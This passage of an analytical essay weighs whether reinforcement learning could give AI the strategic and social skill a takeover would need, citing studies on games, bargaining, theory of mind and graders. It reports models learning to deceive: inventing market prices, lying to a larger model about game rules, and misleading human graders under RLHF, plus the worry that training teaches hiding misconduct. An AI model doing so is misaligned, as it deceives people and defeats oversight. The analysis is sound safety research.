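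Theorists disagree about how much harm the delay does by itself. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves that, under certain assumptions, information about an early step fades exponentially with the number of steps before the final result. In one of the paper's examples, a semiconductor factory has 50 production stages and tests 10,000 finished wafers. If each stage preserves at most 85% of the signal about earlier quality, the final test can reveal the quality of only about the last 47 stages. An inspection partway through helps because information about earlier stages then has to last only until that inspection. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) is more hopeful. Its main theorem is that learning from final results needs more data than learning from feedback on every step, but only by a factor that grows like a power of the number of steps, which is much slower than exponential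 growth.

The two results are compatible, because the hopeful one assumes that the training data adequately cover the situations good strategies lead to, which isn't true in Emadi's setting. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, likewise finds no universal rule for how much harder training gets as the horizon grows. Histories and memoirs may cover ordinary legislative fights decently, but they can't cover an AI's attempt to seize power, since nobody has seen one.

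Waiting for outcomes is a more practical problem. *KLong* (2026), a paper on training an agent for very long tasks, reports that RL on complete attempts was infeasible when a task could take more than 12 hours, so the agent trained under time limits that gradually lengthened. An eight-month campaign lasts about 480 times as long as 12 hours. Faster chips don't help much, because legislators still need time to meet, argue and change their minds.

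Barak and Edelman also doubted that an AI could make up for this by learning on the job. They assumed that a worker takes in about 5,000 tokens a day, or 2 million a year. A trillion tokens of training would then equal about 500,000 years of work (their essay gives 5 million, which seems to be a mistake), so a year on the job would add almost nothing. This argument is persuasive for a single copy of a model, but less so for a company that can collect experience from thousands of copies and use it to train the next version.

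### Confounded: luck and circumstance

Suppose someone advises campaigns to court committee chairs before anyone else, and that this really does raise the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To find out, researchers could flip a coin for each campaign to decide whether it follows the advice. With n campaigns in each group, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of

√((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45)/n) = √(0.4975/n).

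By convention, the researchers accept a 5% risk of detecting an effect that does not exist and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The true difference must then equal 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving 0.05 = 2.80 × √(0.4975/n) gives n ≈ 1,560 campaigns in each group, or about 3,120 in total. Each campaign's result may carry a full bit of information, but less than a hundredth of that bit is about the advice.

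Bigger effects are much easier to detect. It takes about 385 campaigns per group to detect the effect of advice that raises the win rate from 50% to 60%, but about 90 if the advice raises it to 70%. A model could therefore learn to avoid blunders from a modest number of results, but it would take far longer to learn the fine judgments that separate a great strategist from a good one.

A model can also learn from evidence that falls short of scientific proof, though slowly and unreliably. With only 100 campaigns per group, a model that followed the results would pick the better advice about three times in four.

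The shortage of cases is worst for rare struggles over national power, which are also the closest human parallel to a takeover. The United States has held 60 presidential elections since 1788, and 3,120 of them would take more than 12,000 years. The Correlates of War project, a standard academic dataset, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Races for the House of Representatives are more plentiful. If, for illustration, 60 of the 435 seats were close at each election, it would take about a century to reach 3,120 close races. Companies worldwide announce tens of thousands of mergers a year, which would provide enough cases, although it can take years to tell whether a merger has worked.

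All of these numbers assume that strategists are randomly assigned to follow the advice or not. In practice they choose, and their reasons for choosing distort the results. Suppose that publicly threatening opponents adds five percentage points to any campaign's chance of winning, but that teams mostly do it when they are already behind. Leading campaigns win 70% of the time without threats and 75% with them, while trailing campaigns win 30% and 35%. If 80% of the teams that make threats are trailing, teams that make threats win 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 75% = 43% of the time overall. If 80% of the teams that don't make threats are leading, that group wins 62% of the time. A model that learned from these totals would conclude that threats reduce the chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and more data would only make that wrong estimate more precise. To correct it, the model would have to know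 which teams were behind, and in real campaigns much of the relevant information is never recorded.

Developers can learn more from each campaign by looking at smaller results, such as the votes of the 58 members who did not initially favour the housing bill. If the correlation between any two of these votes is 0.1, together they carry about as much information as 58/(1 + 57 × 0.1) ≈ 9 independent votes. Detecting advice that raises the share of members persuaded from 50% to 55% would then take about 180 campaigns per group, which is far fewer than 1,560 but still more than any human adviser runs in a lifetime. Emadi finds a similar limit on repeated attempts by an AI. If the results of attempts from the same starting point have a correlation of 0.1, they never carry more information than ten independent attempts, however many the AI makes.

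### How well trained are human strategists?

People learn strategy under these conditions too. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, and the psychologist Gary Klein for studying people such as fire commanders who make good decisions very quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop reliable intuition only where the environment is regular enough to contain useful cues and where they get long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders often have both, but people who pick individual stocks or forecast politics years ahead do not. Their confidence doesn't indicate how accurate they are.

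Kahneman and Klein counted poker and warfare as regular, even though luck plays a large part in both, because good moves reliably improve the odds. But a poker player can play thousands of hands in a month, while a general may fight in only one or two wars.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political scientist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. On average, they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Tetlock later advised forecasters to concentrate on a "Goldilocks zone" of questions that are neither trivial nor hopelessly unpredictable. Barak and Edelman cite this advice to support their view that extra intelligence helps little over long horizons.

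Tetlock's later research also showed that feedback can improve political forecasting. Most questions in a tournament from 2011 to 2015 had answers within a year. Regular scoring identified a small group of volunteers who consistently did much better than the rest, and a tutorial of about an hour improved accuracy by around 10%.

If human strategists are poorly trained, an AI might need only modest skill to match most of them, which is a serious problem for the view that the difficulty of training will keep AI well below the human level. But a pundit's forecasts are a poor measure of a politician's skill. A party whip who can't predict next year's economy may still know which members will keep their word, because whips find out after every vote who did. An AI attempting a takeover would also face the most capable human groups, which choose their leaders from a large field, rather than the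 average expert.

Good human strategists can't have learned mainly from final results, because nobody lives through enough of them. They presumably learn from how people react in each conversation, from older colleagues and from other people's failures. Much of this information is in pretraining text, and an AI that talks to people all day could learn some of the rest. The arithmetic is strong evidence that training on real-world wins and losses won't produce a good strategist, but much weaker evidence that AI can't acquire the skill another way.

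## Training strategic and social skill without waiting for the world

Developers who cannot wait eight months for a housing vote can train a model on a quicker signal, such as the result of a game, the terms of a bargain with another model, answers about what a character in a story believes, a grader's opinion or a forecast. Models also learn some strategy from written accounts of past campaigns. All of these methods teach something, so verifiable rewards can train strategic and social skills more than the second step of the argument suggests. It is less clear that these skills would work on real people.

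### Games and self-play

In a game, the rules determine the reward. In self-play, a model plays against copies of itself, so developers can generate as many games as their computers can handle. Some two-player games, such as chess and poker, are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is always the other's loss. In these games, certain self-play algorithms converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Legislatures are not zero-sum, because members can gain by cooperating.

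Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory, is closer to politics. Each turn the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once, and no promise is binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an AI that a team at Meta built to play the game. The team had already seen self-play fail at Diplomacy even without conversation. An algorithm trained this way was superhuman in two-player versions but did poorly in games with several humans, because it had not learned what human allies expect.

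Cicero's training therefore penalised strategies that strayed too far from how people play. A separate language model, trained to imitate 12.9 million messages from human games, wrote messages to fit Cicero's planned moves. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once. This is good evidence that RL can teach multiplayer strategy when a program can score the game, but weaker evidence about persuasion, which Cicero learned by imitation. The 40 games also took only 72 hours in total, so the humans had little time to work out how their opponent behaved.

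A newer kind of reward needs neither an opponent nor records of human play. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave a model tables of payoffs for two-player zero-sum games and asked it to propose a strategy for each player. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing theirs alone. For a payoff table A, a row player's strategy p and a column player's strategy q, a program computes how much the two players could gain in total by switching:

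exploitability = maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ

The reward is 1 minus the ratio of this number to twice the range of payoffs. Suppose two players each show a coin, and the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The model proposes that the row player show heads 80% of the time and the column player 50%. The row player can't gain by changing strategy, because the column player shows heads and tails equally often. But the column player could raise its average winnings from 0 to 0.6 per game by always showing tails. Payoffs run from −1 to 1, a range of 2, so the reward is 1 − 0.6/4 = 0.85.

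The researchers trained a model with 9 billion parameters on games with two or three actions per player, then tested it on larger ones. In games with five actions, at least one of the model's four attempts came close to equilibrium 2% of the time before training and 37% of the time after, averaged over three training runs that reached 14%, 40% and 58%. Training the model to copy a solver's answers worked better, at 61%, but with 12 actions both methods nearly always failed. Before training, the model had perfect scores on famous textbook games but succeeded on only 34% of unfamiliar two-action games, so it had probably memorised the famous ones.

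This reward requires a complete payoff table and covers only two players with opposed interests who never talk. A table for 99 legislators who each vote yes or no would have 2⁹⁹ entries, even without including any promises they might make to each other.

### Bargaining with simulated counterparts

In negotiation training, another model can take the place of a human counterpart. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SocialRL, a Microsoft Research project that trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on six bargaining tasks. A program gives each side private preferences and scores the final deal from 0 to 1.

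| Task | What the two sides settle | Score before training | After training on that task | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | Who gets which books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | Who gets which camping supplies | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist | The price of an advertised item | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.746 |
| Job Interview | Salary, holiday and three other terms | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
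| Calendar | The time of a meeting | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace | A price, with the model as buyer | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.985 |
| Average | | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.708 |

In the price tasks, a buyer's reward is (highest price − agreed price)/(highest price − lowest price), limited to the range 0 to 1. In one Craigslist example, the seller listed an item at $275 and the buyer's private target was $209. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid $275, earning a reward of 0. The trained model offered $150 and then $165, refused $250 and settled at $190, earning 1. The Calendar reward similarly measures where the agreed time falls between the worst and best available times.

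In the other three tasks, the program lists every possible deal and finds a fair and efficient one. It then gives the most credit for improvements near that deal. If the fair deal is worth 0.6 to the model, an improvement from 0.4 to 0.6 adds about 0.28 to the reward, while one from 0 to 0.2 adds only 0.09.

RL alone could not teach the model to haggle on Craigslist. As a buyer, the untrained model opened below its target price in only 3% of games, which gave RL too little to reinforce. After the model first imitated examples of better bargaining and then trained with RL, it opened below its target in 78% of games. The untrained model had also revealed its target price in 53% of its messages, and after imitation it did so in only 1%.

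Hua and colleagues tested each of the six trained models on all six tasks. Each row below shows how training on one task changed the scores.

| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | +0.073 | +0.015 | −0.036 | +0.002 | +0.069 | −0.024 |
| CaSiNo | +0.014 | +0.027 | −0.009 | −0.016 | +0.030 | −0.006 |
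| Craigslist | −0.019 | +0.018 | +0.265 | −0.032 | −0.035 | +0.317 |
| Job Interview | +0.027 | +0.035 | +0.010 | +0.115 | +0.072 | −0.013 |
| Calendar | +0.024 | −0.002 | −0.151 | −0.168 | +0.239 | −0.002 |
| Marketplace | −0.025 | −0.012 | +0.184 | −0.108 | −0.033 | +0.664 |

Training on either of the two price tasks made the model much better at the other, but Calendar training made it much worse at haggling and job negotiations. If training had produced a general bargaining skill, the gains should have been more even. Still, one model trained on all six tasks in sequence averaged 0.627, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.613. The researchers used the transfer results to choose the order, and an order that went against those results gave only 0.562.

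The trained model also learned to bluff by citing market prices, although the Craigslist task includes no information about the prices of similar items. The reward depends only on the deal, so inventing evidence carries no penalty unless the counterpart objects. A real seller could look up the prices and might refuse to deal with that buyer again. Hua and colleagues tested their models only against other models, in games that typically lasted three to five turns.

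A model trained against a fixed counterpart can also learn that counterpart's particular weaknesses. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. Over many rounds, both do best if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take them.

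Ordinary RL made models from several families greedy in this game. A 7-billion-parameter model trained against a fixed copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B began to exploit its opponent after about 50 training steps. The smaller model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger one, which was running with little reasoning, accepted this. The researchers then changed the training method to teach models to cooperate with cooperators and retaliate against cheats. This mostly worked, but two of eight runs still produced greedy models. RL can therefore teach a small model to deceive a larger one, but deception that works on one fixed model may not work on people.

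### Questions about what others believe

Bargaining depends partly on theory of mind, working out what another agent believes, wants and intends. Hua and colleagues found that models that could predict a counterpart's next move got better deals, while how well they inferred the counterpart's preferences made little difference. Asking the untrained model to write down the counterpart's preferences and likely next move before acting lowered its average score on four tasks from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it on GPT-5.2's examples of this reasoning raised the score to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on the actions alone.

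Developers can also train theory of mind with questions that have known answers. In a typical story, characters come and go while someone moves beans between containers, and the model must say where Nathan thinks Emma thinks the beans are. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model by giving it 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for the right format. Training on one set of questions about conversations raised accuracy on that set from 27% to 91.5%. But on OpenToM, which they held out of training, the seven trained versions scored 57–62%, about the same as the untrained model's 59%.

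It was especially suspicious that a model trained on questions with up to three layers of belief got 94% right on questions with four layers, but only 73% on questions with one. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely explanation. In 95% of the questions in that dataset, Hi-ToM, the answer is wherever the object was when the outermost character (here Nathan) left, so a model that learns this rule can ignore everyone else's beliefs. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight popular datasets they checked.

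Zhong and colleagues then trained a model of the same size on OpenToM, in which they had found no shortcuts, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 89%. When they changed details in the stories so that the right answers flipped, accuracy fell to 81%. A model that had learned only by imitating correct answers fell from 83% to 66%. This suggests that RL on clean data teaches something closer to real reasoning. But accuracy on a second clean dataset rose only from 67.5% to 70.4%. Accuracy on a third dataset rose more, by nine percentage points, but they had flagged that dataset for shortcuts.

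*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write a short if-then rule linking a character's belief to an action before answering. Their average accuracy was 74%, compared with 67% for models that reasoned freely. But the reward depended only on the format and the final answer, so a model could get the full reward with a useless rule. When GPT-4o-mini was given rules written by the smallest models, its accuracy fell. To reward the reasoning itself, developers need a way to judge its quality.

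### Graders

No program can directly compute whether a memo gives the housing bill's sponsors good advice, but a grading model can score it in seconds. Developers build a learned judge by showing people pairs of answers and training a model to predict which one they prefer. They can also write a rubric, which might give three points for identifying what each wavering member wants and two for a fallback plan, and have a model add up the points.

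But a model trained this way learns to produce whatever the grader overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large judge as the truth, trained smaller judges on its verdicts, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The small judges' scores kept rising, but the large judge's score rose and then fell. In one version, they had the model write many answers and kept the one that a small judge scored highest. The improvement in the large judge's score was roughly d(α − βd), where d measures how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This improvement peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β.

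Human graders have the same weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The training did not make the models more accurate, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

Strategy is probably more exposed to this problem than programming, because the grader cannot run the plan to see whether it works. A model that fools its graders may have become a worse strategist but a better persuader, which would still concern someone worried about takeover. In his discussion with Barak and Edelman, Christiano raised the related worry that if developers reward an AI for succeeding but penalise individual steps that people dislike, they will probably train it to hide what it is doing.

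### Forecasts

Forecasting lets developers use real outcomes without running a campaign. A common penalty is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability that the model gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The penalty's slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is smallest when p = q. The model therefore does best by giving its honest estimate, and it gains nothing by flattering a grader.

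Developers don't always have to wait for the outcome either. They can train a model on questions that were resolved after its training text ends, as long as it doesn't see news that reveals the answers. Turtel and colleagues did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), using questions from a prediction market. Their 14-billion-parameter model was at least as accurate as OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, and its probabilities were much better calibrated.

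Luck still makes the signal noisy. Suppose events in some category happen 60% of the time, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 50%. Their average penalties are 0.24 and 0.25. Telling them apart takes about 750 independent questions, by the same standard that required 3,120 campaigns to detect good advice. Prediction markets can supply thousands of questions.

Training a model to forecast may not make it a good strategist. It may learn that a legislator will probably vote against a bill without learning which offer would change her mind. Developers could ask it how she would vote after each of five offers, but the bill's sponsors will make only one, so nobody will find out how she would have voted after the other four.

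### What models learn from text

Barak suggested in the same discussion that current training methods are almost incompatible with long-term goals, because they need a huge number of small corrections, each based on a quick score. Christiano partly agreed, but argued that a model can learn a lot about the long run from short predictions. For example, understanding how a promise in the first week affected the vote eight months later helps a model predict the last chapter of a book about a housing bill, and the model can read about all eight months in seconds.

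*How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes a similar point about chess, where predicting a player's next move requires thinking about the moves that could follow. It adds that pretraining adjusts how a model processes earlier words to help it predict later ones. The model may therefore give up a little accuracy on the next word to do better on the rest of the text.

Christiano thought that most planning is ordinary short-term reasoning about long-term questions, although he was less sure that this holds for forming new concepts or understanding a field deeply. If he is right, a modest amount of RL on real results could make a model noticeably better at choosing among steps that people already understand. Barak expected something similar, and gave the example of a self-driving car that would cross the United States by making many short trips, without ever having trained on a reward that came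 only at the end of the journey. Christiano added that much longer training on final results could produce new and more frightening behaviour, though it might be very expensive.

This is a strong reason to expect AI to become at least a competent strategist, but a weaker reason to expect it to outdo the best human groups, because text mostly records what people noticed and chose to publish. Memoirs flatter their authors, and many political bargains leave no record at all. A model might still surpass the people it learned from by combining their knowledge. But to train it much further, developers need a way to score strategies that gives a better one a higher score even when nobody has used it before.

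### People who adapt over months

None of the experiments above involved people who got to know the AI over months, as legislators would. Developers could test a model against such people, and money might not be the main obstacle. Suppose 58 volunteers played the undecided members in a mock campaign, each for an hour a week over 35 weeks, at $20 an hour. One campaign would cost $40,600, and 3,120 would cost about $127 million, which a leading AI company could afford. The campaigns could all run at once, but each round would take eight months to produce final results, and the volunteers' careers would not depend on the vote.

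| Method | Cost of one episode | What goes unchecked, besides how people adapt over months |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Computing time for one game | Whether human allies would accept the strategy |
| Equilibrium reward | Seconds of computing time | Anything that does not fit in a payoff table |
| Simulated bargaining | A few turns between two models | Whether the model's claims are true, and whether people would react as its counterpart did |
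| Theory-of-mind questions | One short answer | Whether the model followed the story or found a shortcut |
| Graders | One answer and one reading of it | Whether the advice would work |
| Forecasts | One answer, plus a wait if the outcome is not yet known | What would have happened if someone had acted differently |
| Imitation | Reading one text | Whether an untried strategy would be better |

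## Testing whether maths and code training improves social reasoning

Training a model on mathematics and code might also improve its social skill, so developers may not have to train that skill directly. That would undermine the third step of the argument, and a fairly simple experiment can test whether this happens. Researchers make two copies of a base model, which is a model that has had only pretraining. They train one copy by RL on mathematics and code and leave the other unchanged. Then they give both the same social tasks, such as predicting how the 58 members who did not initially favour the housing bill will vote. Both copies started with the same knowledge of people, so any difference in their scores comes from the extra training or from chance. If the unchanged copy gets 70% right, detecting an improvement to 75% takes about 1,250 questions per copy, by the same standard as for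 the campaign advice.

A base model tends to continue a text rather than answer a question, so it can fail a test even when it has the knowledge to pass. RL on almost any task with a fixed answer format would help it learn to answer. A good experiment therefore adds a third copy trained only to follow instructions. If the maths-trained copy does no better than this one, there is little reason to think that maths training improved its social reasoning.

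Comparing released reasoning models with released models that answer straight away is easier, but it gives weaker evidence. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o differ in much more than RL on mathematics, and outsiders do not know all the differences. Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, let users switch thinking on and off, which keeps everything else the same. But both modes use a model that has already had the RL, so the comparison measures the benefit of thinking before answering. If the training had improved both modes equally, the comparison would show no effect.

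### Reasoning models and questions about beliefs

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared released models on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. Hi-ToM uses stories about moved objects, ToMATO uses conversations between role-playing characters, and ToMBench covers a wide range of emotions, desires and intentions. The table shows how many percentage points the reasoning model was ahead or behind in each pairing.

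| Reasoning model and its counterpart | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and GPT-4o | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| o3 and GPT-4o | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on and off | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on and off | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |
| Average | −1.0 | −2.9 | +2.8 |

Across all 15 comparisons, the reasoning models were 0.3 points worse on average. R1 is clearly better than V3 at mathematics and code, but whatever made it better there did not produce a similar advantage here.

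Gong and colleagues also argue that long thinking makes performance worse, which they call "slow thinking collapse". When they raised o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8% to 69.3%. R1's errors on the same questions clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. Their explanation is that a model can check each intermediate result in maths but has nothing to check against when it keeps rethinking a story about beliefs, so it may abandon a correct first answer.

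Some of these errors may be answers cut off by a token limit. Gong and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it. At the usual four or so characters per token, that is about 8,000 characters, which is where R1's errors begin to cluster. Forcing an answer at 1,500 tokens would fix the cut-off answers whether or not long thinking is harmful. Hard questions could also cause both long responses and wrong answers. On ToMATO, where the questions have fewer layers of belief, changing the reasoning effort made almost no difference.

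The question format also mattered. When the researchers removed the multiple-choice options from Hi-ToM, R1's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, a gain about as large as the gap between R1 and V3. With the options visible, R1 had often tried to justify one of them instead of working through the story. Hi-ToM also has the shortcut that Zhong and colleagues found. So the study is decent evidence that reasoning models have no large, automatic advantage in theory of mind, but weak evidence that long thinking makes them worse at it.

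### Steadier answers

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, are more positive about reasoning models. They wrote 14 new questions that made small changes to classic theory-of-mind tests, because such changes had once tripped up GPT-3. Claude with thinking on got full marks on ten of the questions and none on the other four. With thinking off, it averaged 70% on the same ten and again got nothing on the other four.

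Many of the marks Claude lost were for mistakes it corrected when asked to explain. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer because Jake had packed the box himself. De Haan and colleagues hypothesise that RL probably made models more reliable at finding reasoning they were already capable of, rather than giving them new reasoning about minds. They note that Claude with thinking off is not a base model.

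Answering consistently is still very useful. De Haan and colleagues also looked at scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues had published in 2025 for older models. One of the tests, FANToM, gives credit only if a model correctly answers every question in a set about a conversation. GPT-4o did this 11% of the time and o1-preview 44%. If each set had ten independent questions, raising accuracy per question from 80% to 92% would produce roughly that difference, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11 and 0.92¹⁰ is about 0.43. Someone trying to get a housing bill passed also has to be right about many people at once, so a modest gain in reliability could matter more than it seems.

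But more reasoning did not raise o3-mini's average score on another test, which mixes stories in which a character has a false belief with stories in which the belief is true. As the model's reasoning effort went from low to high, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, leaving the average at 64%. The extra reasoning apparently made the model more likely to assume that a character was mistaken, without making it better overall at telling the two kinds of story apart.

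Something similar may explain two of the four questions that Claude always failed. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while Adu is at school, Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is in plain sight when Adu returns, but Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, and called the story a classic false-belief task. De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they could not picture the room. It seems at least as likely that they recognised a well-known test and gave the usual answer to it.

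To test whether RL adds new reasoning, researchers would need to give the base model many attempts at each question, as de Haan and colleagues suggest. If the model ever succeeds, it arguably had the ability before RL. Multiple-choice questions wouldn't work for this test, because 16 random guesses among four options include the right answer 99% of the time. The test needs questions that a model is very unlikely to get right by guessing, even over many attempts.

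### Maths training under controlled conditions

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the best-controlled experiment here, though it did not test social skills. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, they trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 maths problems. They trained one copy with RL, rewarding each correct final answer, and another with supervised training, to imitate correct worked solutions from a larger model.

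| Task | Base model | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Science questions | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| Common sense about time | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
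| Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

Both kinds of training improved mathematics about equally, but imitation badly damaged several other skills, while RL damaged none of them. Huan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they surveyed more than 20 released models. Most models that were good at mathematics had not carried their gains into other areas, and those that had were usually trained with RL.

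It is harder to say how much RL helped outside mathematics. Huan and colleagues summarise transfer by dividing a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain on mathematics. For the last four rows of the table, this comes to about 29%. But a low starting score inflates relative gains, and most of the total comes from the conversation questions, where the base model scored 10%. Without those questions, the figure is about 5%. The base model may have scored so low on them partly because it did not answer in the expected form, which is the problem a third copy would expose.

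Huan and colleagues also measured how much each kind of training changed the models' choice of words. When writing a resignation email, the copy trained with RL ranked only 14 tokens differently from the base model, compared with 158 for a copy trained by imitation. This helps to explain why RL on mathematics did so little damage. It also makes it somewhat less likely that such training teaches a model much that is new about people, although a few changed words can sometimes change the direction of a whole argument.

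### From games to mathematics

Transfer in the opposite direction, from games to maths, looks stronger. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker and a small negotiation game against themselves. The training contained no maths problems, yet Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its average to only 39.7%. Models that had already received more training gained much less from self-play. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained two points, and a small model trained on R1's reasoning gained 1.4.

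Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for habits that appeared in both the games and the maths solutions. Late in training, the model under study worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games and 28% of maths solutions. A poker player who compares the loss from folding with the likely loss from calling is practising a kind of arithmetic, so it isn't surprising that this helps with mathematics.

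Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to strengthen this effect. They used the same three games but had GPT-4 score the model's reasoning after each one. The usual signal, A, measures how much better the game went than expected. They replaced it with

Aφ + 0.2ψ,

where φ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for more abstract reasoning, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 and rewards reasoning that deepens and adapts from turn to turn. If a model wins through reasoning that GPT-4 considers specific to the game, φ is 0 and the win itself teaches it nothing. The trained model's accuracy on programming problems rose by ten points, and its score on a hard maths competition doubled from 10% to 20%, which on a 30-question test means six right answers instead of three.

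These gains may be unreliable. Liu and colleagues reported that their method raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.4% to 61.6% on one maths competition. When Feng and colleagues ran the official code on the same base model, they got 45%, lower than the 50% the model scored without any game training.

Even if the gains are real, they don't show that mathematics improves social skill. Poker requires both calculation and reading an opponent. Practice at poker can improve calculation, which then helps with mathematics, but practice at mathematics has no obvious benefit for reading opponents. Feng and colleagues give an example of reasoning that deserves a φ near 0, in which a player folds because an opponent's bet usually indicates strength. That is a crude inference about another person's mind, and their method discourages the model from relying on it because it doesn't help with mathematics.

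Liu and colleagues' results on other games are more relevant to this question. They tested their models against Gemini 2.0 Flash, including in a game about deception that none of the models had trained on.

| Training | Wins at the deception game | Wins at the negotiation game |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 49.6% | 15.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 79.9% | 30.5% |
| Negotiation game | 82.8% | 39.1% |
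| All three games | 84.0% | 33.2% |
| Ordinary instruction training, no games | 75.5% | 46.2% |

Tic-tac-toe involves no conversation, so training on it is the closest these experiments come to purely technical training. It appears to have raised the model's success at deception by 30 points. But a model with ordinary instruction training and no game training came within about four points of that result, and it negotiated better than the model that had specialised in negotiation. Most of the apparent transfer could therefore come from learning to follow the rules and give usable answers.

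### Depth or breadth

Ord guesses that RL produces deep but narrow gains, which is a reason to expect little transfer from maths and code to social reasoning. In his Oxford AIGI article, he gives examples from DeepMind. Training an agent on one Atari game usually made it worse at learning another, though the company had hoped it would learn faster. DeepMind also had an agent that was superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe against a child. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that no developer had picked out, from fashion advice to the politics of the Ming dynasty. When a new model did better on a test, it had usually also improved in areas that nobody had tested. Ord expects this to become less true as developers devote more of their computing power to RL.

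The results from Huan and colleagues only partly fit this. Unlike the Atari agents, their RL copy did not get worse at other tasks, presumably because it started with what it had learned in pretraining. But its gain in following instructions was tiny, as Ord would expect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a reason to expect broader generalisation. It sets out a mathematical framework for why RL makes some of a model's traits more common, and predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model.

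A simplified example shows why varied training environments could matter. Suppose each useful episode multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.01, and training lasts 1,000 episodes. In a single environment, a local trick and a general strategy both grow about 21,000-fold, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If developers divide the episodes equally among ten environments, each local trick is useful in only 100 episodes and grows 2.7-fold. The general strategy is useful in all 1,000, so it can overtake the tricks even if it started out a thousand times rarer.

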